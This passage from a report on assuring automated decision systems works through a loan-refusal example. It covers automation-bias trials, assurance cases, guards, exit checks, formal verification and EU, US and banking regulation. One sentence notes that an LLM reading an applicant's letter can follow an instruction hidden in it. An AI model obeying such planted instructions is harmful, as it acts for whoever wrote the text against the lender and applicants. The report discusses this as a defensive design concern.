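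Many organisations rely mainly on a person to approve each output. That person adds safety only by noticing wrong outputs, but people tend to accept automated advice without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military that attributed this bias to how people divide their attention.

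### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

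| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The gap in reasoning scores was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

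Warning doctors that an LLM's advice may be wrong seems to help them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which showed the average rating from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have produced the gain. If all three rating models shared an error, the light would still have been green.

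Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. After answering, the doctors saw an LLM's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported it. They could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers.

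Whether they followed the LLM depended heavily on its citations:

| | A source seemed to support the LLM | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, LLM right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, LLM wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a supported answer makes sense on average. The LLM was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the errors a doctor catches by checking citations will mostly be those with poor citations. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

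The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the advice is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a neural network whose prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its advice in 32 of the 5,264, or 0.6%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found more harm in a task where experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure seemed to push the experts' estimates further from the truth, but it didn't make harmful changes more common.

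Richer displays can make people agree with an AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people accepted 67.8% of its correct advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. With another, they accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

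*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people judge an AI's answers to questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also saw an LLM's explanation recovered from 47.5%, still less than half, and accepted more of the AI's correct answers. In the hospital trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations restored little of the accuracy lost to biased advice. Explanations may have helped more with the law school questions because each question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

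Adding a person does not guarantee a better result than the machine alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors working with an LLM did not clearly outperform the LLM by itself.

Practice with feedback might make reviewers more useful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to an LLM's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answer after each one. A loan officer rarely gets such feedback, but the lender could supply some by adding letters with known errors to the queue and telling officers which ones they missed. The lender could also use the results to measure how much the review helps. If officers catch 40% of planted errors and the LLM makes mistakes in 5% of its letters, about 3% of letters will still go out wrong, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as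 planted ones.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

If reviewers miss many errors, the lender needs other grounds for trusting its system. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants set out such grounds in an assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as having three parts. Claims are statements about properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument explains why the evidence establishes the lower-level claims and why those claims together establish the top-level claim.

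For the three hand-written rules, the top claim might be "the program refuses an applicant only when a lawful policy requires it". Four lower claims could support it:

- The policy is lawful. (Evidence: a lawyer's review.)
- The rules implement the policy. (Evidence: all eight rows of the decision table.)
- The facts about each applicant are correct. (Evidence: a comparison of sampled records with payslips.)
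- Nothing else in the program can affect the decision. (Evidence: an inspection of the code.)

The argument is that a wrongful refusal can come only from a bad policy, a bad rule, a wrong fact or interference from another part of the program. A critic can challenge this by looking for a fifth cause, such as a change in the law after the lawyer's review. To cover that cause, the case also needs a claim about who watches for new laws.

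This structure would have suited Robodebt, because an honest case would have needed evidence that income averaging was lawful, and the department's own advice was that it was unlawful.

No policy defines who will default on a loan, so people check a statistical model by measuring its error rates and calibration instead of using a decision table. They must also assume that future applicants will resemble past ones, and the evidence for that is always incomplete. Inspecting a deep neural network's weights adds almost nothing, so people rely on tests, preferably with data from places not represented in its training data.

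The fourth claim is especially hard to support for an LLM. It requires what Bloomfield and Rushby call innocuity, which means that any part of a system that its requirements don't call for must have no unacceptable effect. The lender needs the model to read a letter, but the same model can follow an instruction hidden in the letter, and nobody can remove that ability by deleting a few lines of code.

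Some experiments work on any kind of system. For example, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests repeating a query with the person's race or gender changed and comparing the decisions. Deleting race from the data is a weaker approach, because a model may infer it from other data, such as a postcode.

### Guards around a part that nobody can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that tests can ever provide strong assurance for a large learned component. They would rather add a guard, a simpler program that checks each action the component proposes and can block or override it. Engineers can understand the guard almost completely, so the assurance case can rely on the guard and include little about the learned component.

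Automatic emergency braking is one example. A self-driving car uses neural networks to recognise what is around it, but the emergency brake needs only equations for how the car moves and a simple sensor such as radar. Engineers can give strong assurance that such a brake will work within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

The guard needs a separate sensor. It would not stop the car from hitting a pedestrian the neural networks had missed if it relied on those networks for its list of nearby objects.

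Simple guards also raise false alarms, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a middle layer between the main system and the emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a second learned system might detect only a "possible obstruction" and make the car change lanes early, so that the emergency brake is needed less often.

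Such layers help only to the extent that they fail on different cases. If the main system is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker misses 10% of those errors, errors in 0.1% of cases get past both. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, the checker might miss half of the errors, and 0.5% would get past. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that diverse layers generally make a system more reliable, but that it is difficult to show how much they help in a particular case.

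For loans, fixed rules might stop the statistical model from approving anyone with debt above 60% of income or refusing anyone with debt below 10%. These rules would catch gross mistakes, such as those caused by a corrupted file. They would not catch a mistake about an applicant at 34%, where the lender most needs the model.

A program can easily check that an X-ray belongs to the right patient. Checking a neural network's finding of "no pneumonia" is harder, because the checker must be able to detect pneumonia. The hospital would need another neural network or a doctor for that.

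Bloomfield and Rushby think general-purpose LLMs are even harder to guard, partly because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for, so a guard can enforce only broad standards such as legality. Their claim that LLMs have no model of the world and are therefore completely unpredictable goes too far. Circuit tracing has found intermediate facts inside a model, such as Texas when it works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, and error rates on a narrow task do predict performance on similar cases. The case for guards still holds, because nobody can rule out a wrong output.

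When an LLM has one narrow job, the lender can list many of the ways its output could be wrong and write a check for each.

### An LLM extracts the facts and rules decide

Suppose the LLM reads an applicant's letters and fills in a form with ten fields, such as income, debt and the date of the last missed payment. A rules-based program then applies the lending policy to the form. There is a complete decision trace from the completed form to the decision, and the LLM can't make up a reason for refusal because it never writes one.

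The rules can't repair a wrong fact, however sound they are. If the LLM gets each field right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the share of forms with no errors is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

so about one form in ten contains a mistake. The result is very sensitive to the accuracy per field:

| Accuracy per field | Forms with all ten fields right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
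| 99.9% | 99% |

Real errors probably cluster, because a badly scanned letter can spoil several fields at once. With ten fields per form and 99% accuracy per field, the share of fully correct forms can range from 90%, if no form has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall on the same 1% of forms.

Some wrong fields are also harmless. If the LLM reads our applicant's income as 31,000 instead of 30,000, the debt is 39% of income and the program still refuses the loan. But if the LLM drops a zero from the debt, the program may approve it.

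A rule can reject a negative income or a date in the future, but it would accept an incorrect debt of 1,200 because the amount is plausible. The lender could have a second LLM read the same letters and ask a person to resolve every disagreement between the two models. Suppose the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, perhaps because the letter is ambiguous, and the person resolves every disagreement correctly. Each field is then right 99.5% of the time, and about 95% of forms are fully correct. Asking applicants to confirm the form might catch more errors, since they know their own debts, although an applicant who benefits from a mistake may not mention it.

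An LLM can also be paired with a traditional machine learning model. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM propose up to ten rules in plain English for tasks such as spotting fake reviews. For each case, the LLM judged whether each rule pointed to yes, pointed to no or didn't apply. A logistic regression then weighted these judgements and made the prediction. This was more accurate and more stable than the alternatives they tested. Letting the LLM decide from the rules, with or without the weights, gave mixed and often worse results. The LLM was good at reading the cases and suggesting rules, but less reliable at weighing the rules.

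### An LLM drafts and rules verify

In the opposite arrangement, the LLM writes the refusal letter and a program checks it before anyone sends it. Such a program could easily catch the invented court decision and the wrong debt ratio in the letter from the section on hallucination.

The false claim about paragraph 4 is harder to catch. The program can require an exact quotation for every claim about the policy, which would stop the LLM from citing words that aren't there. The repeatable pipeline for medical device documents includes a similar check. But suppose paragraph 4 reads "debt must not exceed 35% of income, except for existing customers". A letter that quotes only the words before the comma would pass the check but could mislead an existing customer.

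Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call such a gate an exit check. The organisation sets the conditions before the model runs, and a draft has no effect until it meets them. Repeated runs can produce different letters, but this does no harm if the letters agree on everything that later steps use, such as the decision, the amounts and the cited paragraph.

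If the program asks for a new draft whenever one fails, it filters out the errors it can detect and leaves the others. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, and the check passes every good draft and a tenth of the bad ones. The share of accepted letters with an error is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.1}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.1} \approx 2.4\%$$

This is a large improvement on 20%, but the check can't detect any of the remaining errors, so running it again won't help.

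A check on the final output comes too late if the model can act as it works, for example by sending an email or changing a record. Mandl and colleagues cite an experiment with AI agents in which checking only the output had mixed effects on how repeatable the runs were. When a program also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before the agent used any tools, most configurations became fully repeatable.

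### An LLM writes the program and tools check it

The LLM could also write the lending program and then take no part in individual decisions. People and tools check the program once, and then it runs like any other rules-based system. Reviewers can check a few pages of rules more carefully than thousands of letters, but any error they miss will affect every applicant the faulty rule applies to.

A proof can replace a reviewer for some properties. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every allowed input. It used to take experts years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

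According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. They already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any make it crash. Claude turned these tests into precise statements. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the result as proofs that no input of up to 64 MB causes a memory error. The proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions was about 600,000 lines long.

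Nobody could read that much, but a separate program called Rocq checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an LLM hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the LLM has to try again. Few tasks have such a good check. Finding a proof is hard, but a small, well-understood program can recognise a wrong one. Checkers can also have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how people cross-check proofs in Lean, a similar language, with versions of its checker written in different programming languages.

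The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

The guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, in a simulated Linux environment. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't cover the compiled code they run, even when it comes from the same source code. A library that never makes a memory error can still return the wrong answer.

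A lending program could also be proved to meet its specification and still refuse the wrong people. To rule that out, someone would have to state the lending policy as a property to prove, such as "the program never approves an applicant whose debt exceeds 35% of income". If that property misstated the policy, the proof would not show that the program follows the policy. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

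Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much a stated rule is worth. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it should follow:

| Method | Given only the code | Also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
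| Fuzzing with an LLM's help | 0 | 1 |

The model may have memorized some of the older bugs from its training data. But it was tested on the same 21 bugs each time, so memorization doesn't easily explain why the rule made such a difference. Writing such rules is probably the most useful contribution the lender's policy staff can make, and they can do it without reading any code.

Tools can also produce more findings than people can check. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them by 22 May 2026. About 91% of those reviewed were real, so the rest probably include thousands of real flaws and many false alarms.

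### After something changes

All of this evidence describes the system as it was when someone checked it. How much the lender has to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | Rules that use its conclusion or match the same cases | The decision table, and past cases that meet the rule's conditions |
| A retrained statistical model or network | Every score | Error rates, calibration and the cut-off on recent cases, and whose decisions changed |
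| An LLM's prompt, version or supplier | Every output | Accuracy for each field, the share of errors that the checks catch, and a sample of letters |
| A form, database or scanner | What an input means | Every system that uses that input |

Updating an LLM can make an unchanged check less effective. If the old model misquoted the policy and the new one quotes it exactly but selectively, more letters will pass the quotation check and the check will miss more of the errors. A higher pass rate therefore doesn't prove that the new model is better.

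Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to code he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the newest version of the proof tool could no longer prove it. He expected the repair to take several days of focused work and gave the job to an AI agent.

Some changes are unannounced, so the lender also has to monitor results. Suppose it handles 200 applications a week and normally refuses 30%. Chance alone can move the weekly figure by about 6 points either way. A jump to 40% would justify an investigation, but a shift to 33% would take months to confirm. The refusal rate could also stay at 30% while the system refuses different people, so the lender should also track each rule, each field and each group of applicants. Actual defaults are the best evidence, but they take the longest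 to arrive.

Investigating a failure takes good records. Bloomfield and Rushby say that logging may count as a critical function, and cite how hard it was to show conclusively that Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, had failed. For a process that includes an LLM, Mandl and colleagues propose recording the starting state, the path the run took, the outcome of the exit check and the accepted result. An investigator can then see why the process accepted a letter, even if the model would write a different one today.

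## What do laws and regulators require?

Most legal duties depend on what a program is used for, such as deciding on loans or reading scans, though a few depend on how it works. A lender, for example, may have to show its evidence to a regulator or give its reasons to an applicant.

### Which programs count as AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies only to "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines these as machine-based systems that have some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Because adapting is optional, a model with fixed weights can qualify. A recital (part of the law's introductory text) excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

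The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to clarify this boundary. They count machine learning as AI, along with "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. One example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, a description that fits MYCIN. The definition excludes basic data processing, such as a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month.

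It is unclear whether the lender's three hand-written rules count as AI under the guidelines. They would almost certainly be basic data processing in an ordinary spreadsheet, but the CLIPS engine works by matching and chaining, which the guidelines list among the operations of knowledge-based AI. Both versions could refuse exactly the same people. The guidelines also seem inconsistent about medicine, since a later paragraph refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

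It is also unclear whether the Act covers logistic regression. One paragraph excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude logistic regression itself, or only tools that make it run faster. A model that learns from past loans to predict defaults fits the general definition well, so the lender would be wise to assume that the Act covers it. The Act clearly covers the neural network and the LLM.

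The Commission suggests that long use can indicate that a system falls outside the definition of an AI system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that length of use should be irrelevant. That seems right, because an old model can wrongly refuse a loan as easily as a new one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

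Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside the Act, so a program can do great harm without meeting the definition of AI.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, and its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses. Annex III lists some of these, including recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts.

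The duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so they do not yet bind the lender. But according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system has applied since August 2026. It already covers a lender whose LLM chats with applicants.

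Four of the coming duties bear directly on the differences between the systems:

- **Logging.** Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives six months as the minimum time for keeping logs.
- **Transparency.** artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
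- **Human oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. It specifically mentions automation bias, which the previous section showed is hard to overcome.
- **Accuracy.** The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions for use along with the measure used.

None of these duties requires an interpretable model, and Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain, such as the time of each use and who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. The lender must therefore work out for itself what an investigator would need from its logs.

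The duties are the same for every kind of system that the Act covers, but the evidence differs. This would be a reasonable start:

| Duty | Rules-based system | Statistical model | Deep neural network | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Facts, rule version, rules that fired | Inputs, model version, score | Inputs, model version, score | Full prompt, model version, settings, output |
| Transparency | Rules in plain language | Weights or curves, and the meaning of the score | Meaning of the score, and known weak spots | Known weak spots, and a warning about stated reasons |
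| Oversight | Power to correct facts and override rules | Review of cases near the cut-off | An independent reading of some cases | Checks of figures and sources, tested with planted errors |
| Accuracy | Decision table, and results on real cases | Error rates and calibration | Error rates on data from several places | Error rates for one prompt and version, over repeated runs |

The kind of system also affects who may assess it. Some high-risk products and biometric systems need approval from an outside body. The 2026 regulation gives these bodies separate competence codes for expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body whose only code is for expert systems therefore can't approve an LLM.

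Systems already in use before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring system launched before December 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). The exemption also gives the lender a reason to keep an old model after recent defaults show that it needs replacing.

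### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions about people whatever the technique, whether three spreadsheet rules or an LLM refuses an application. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

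The meaning of "solely" can be disputed when a loan officer approves whatever the system recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on how to explain such decisions in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the agency had assessed her, but the agency argued that its method was a trade secret.

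The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

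For our applicant, the explanations might be:

- **Rules-based system:** "We refuse anyone whose debt is above 35% of income. Yours is 40%."
- **Logistic regression:** "We estimate the risk of default from your debt, income and missed payments. With the same missed payment, we would have approved you if your debt had been just under 34% of your income."
- **Deep neural network:** a similar statement, once the lender has found a counterfactual by search.
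- **LLM:** "Without the missed payment, approval would have been much more likely." The lender can't promise more if the model's answers vary between runs.

Printing the regression formula would fully describe the calculation but fail the Court's test, because the applicant would not understand it. A fluent letter written by an LLM could also fail, even though the applicant would understand it, because it might not describe the procedure actually applied.

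The AI Act also includes a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was not postponed, but it depends on a high-risk classification that applies only from December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

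An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited impact because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. But Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be *solely* automated, so it could help an applicant even if a loan officer had signed the refusal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation such as "we used an AI system and considered your finances" would not meet that standard.

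### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a narrower but more concrete duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

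There is no exception for systems that are hard to explain. If the lender uses the hand-written rules, the reason is the debt, and the lender must not mention the missed payment because no rule used it.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed have an average debt of 45% of income and 0.4 missed payments. The logistic regression then gives:

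| Compared with | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4(0.40 − 0.25) = 0.60 | 0.8(1 − 0.2) = 0.64 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 4(0.40 − 0.45) = −0.20 | 0.8(1 − 0.4) = 0.48 |

The first comparison gives two reasons for the refusal. The second gives only the missed payment, because our applicant has less debt than the typical person who barely passed. Both letters would follow an accepted method, but the applicant might work on paying off debt after receiving the first and not after receiving the second.

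A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate the reasons with a method such as SHAP, or by changing the applicant's details and rerunning the network. Since explanation methods can disagree, the lender should choose one before it sees the results and check that the reasons it gives affect the decision.

An LLM's own account of its reasons is not enough. In the earlier example, the model's explanation cited the debt, but reruns with one fact changed pointed to the missed payment, so the letter should give the missed payment as the reason. Even this evidence is indirect, because the reruns show what usually drives the model's decisions, not what drove this one. A lender would find the duty much easier to meet if the LLM extracted the facts and rules made the decision.

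### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its own models, since a bad model can cause large losses. Their rules on "model risk management" cover documentation, independent validation and monitoring. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed such rules for the Financial Stability Institute in 2025 and found that few mention explainability, but many imply it, for example by expecting validators to judge whether a model is conceptually sound.

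A strict requirement to explain how a model reached each result is hard to meet with a deep neural network. Post-hoc methods only partly help. Besides the instability described earlier, the paper lists four weaknesses:

- An explanation may not match how the model actually decided.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
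- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

Third-party models are harder still, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how they work. In a 2024 UK survey that the paper cites, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. The United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, but the US and Japanese guidelines in the review let firms adapt their validation to the information available.

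Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. It should also be ready to withdraw the model quickly if serious flaws appear.

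One proposal for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold is to limit AI to certain types of risk or set a stricter "output floor". The international Basel III rules already set this floor at 72.5% of the requirement under standard formulas. If those formulas require 100 million and a bank's own models suggest 60 million, the bank must still hold 72.5 million. A hypothetical floor of 85% would further limit the damage from a faulty AI model, without anyone having to understand the model.

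The proposal makes sense for risks that fall mainly on the bank, but its safeguards have gaps. A network that relies on a shortcut can pass every stability test, and human reviewers miss many errors. A supervisor's waiver wouldn't remove the lender's duty under the GDPR or Regulation B to explain a refusal to an applicant.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial regulator OSFI, defines models to include judgement-based methods as well as statistics and AI, so the lender's 35% rule could count as a model even if it falls outside the EU's definition of AI. OSFI expects riskier models to receive more scrutiny. It published the final guideline in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027.

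The main US guidance in the 2025 review dates from 2011, and a 2021 handbook for bank examiners covers AI. Under the handbook, examiners consider whether a model's explainability is appropriate to its use, so a bank might justify using a neural network to sort post but not to refuse loans. Agencies can revise this supervisory guidance without new legislation, so banks need to check whether it has changed since the review.

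### Medical devices

For a network that reads chest X-rays, regulators care more about whether it works than whether each patient receives an explanation. A credit applicant can point out that a debt on their record is wrong, but few patients could dispute a network's reading of a shadow on their lung, so they depend on someone having tested the network properly. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover Annex I products such as medical devices, although the GDPR still applies to solely automated decisions.

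The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision could do, whatever technique the software uses. Software whose decisions could cause death or irreversible harm goes into the highest class. Manufacturers need clinical evidence, and must design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatability would be fairly easy to achieve with a set of rules, but harder with most of the commercial LLMs that Suzuki tested. For a neural network intended for many hospitals, the clinical evidence should include scans from different hospitals and machines, with enough cases of the disease to keep the margin of error small.

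Changing an approved medical device can make it unsafe, so regulators also control updates. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

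For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the network still detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a separate test set and raises false alarms for no more than 10% of other patients. Extending the network to detect lung cancer would need a new application. Similarly, a change foreseen in the original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act.

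Such a plan can work for any of the four kinds of system if the manufacturer controls the updates. For a rules-based system, it might specify which thresholds the manufacturer may change and which rows of the decision table to retest. A device that relies on a rented LLM is much harder to fit into a plan, because the provider might change the model without notice.
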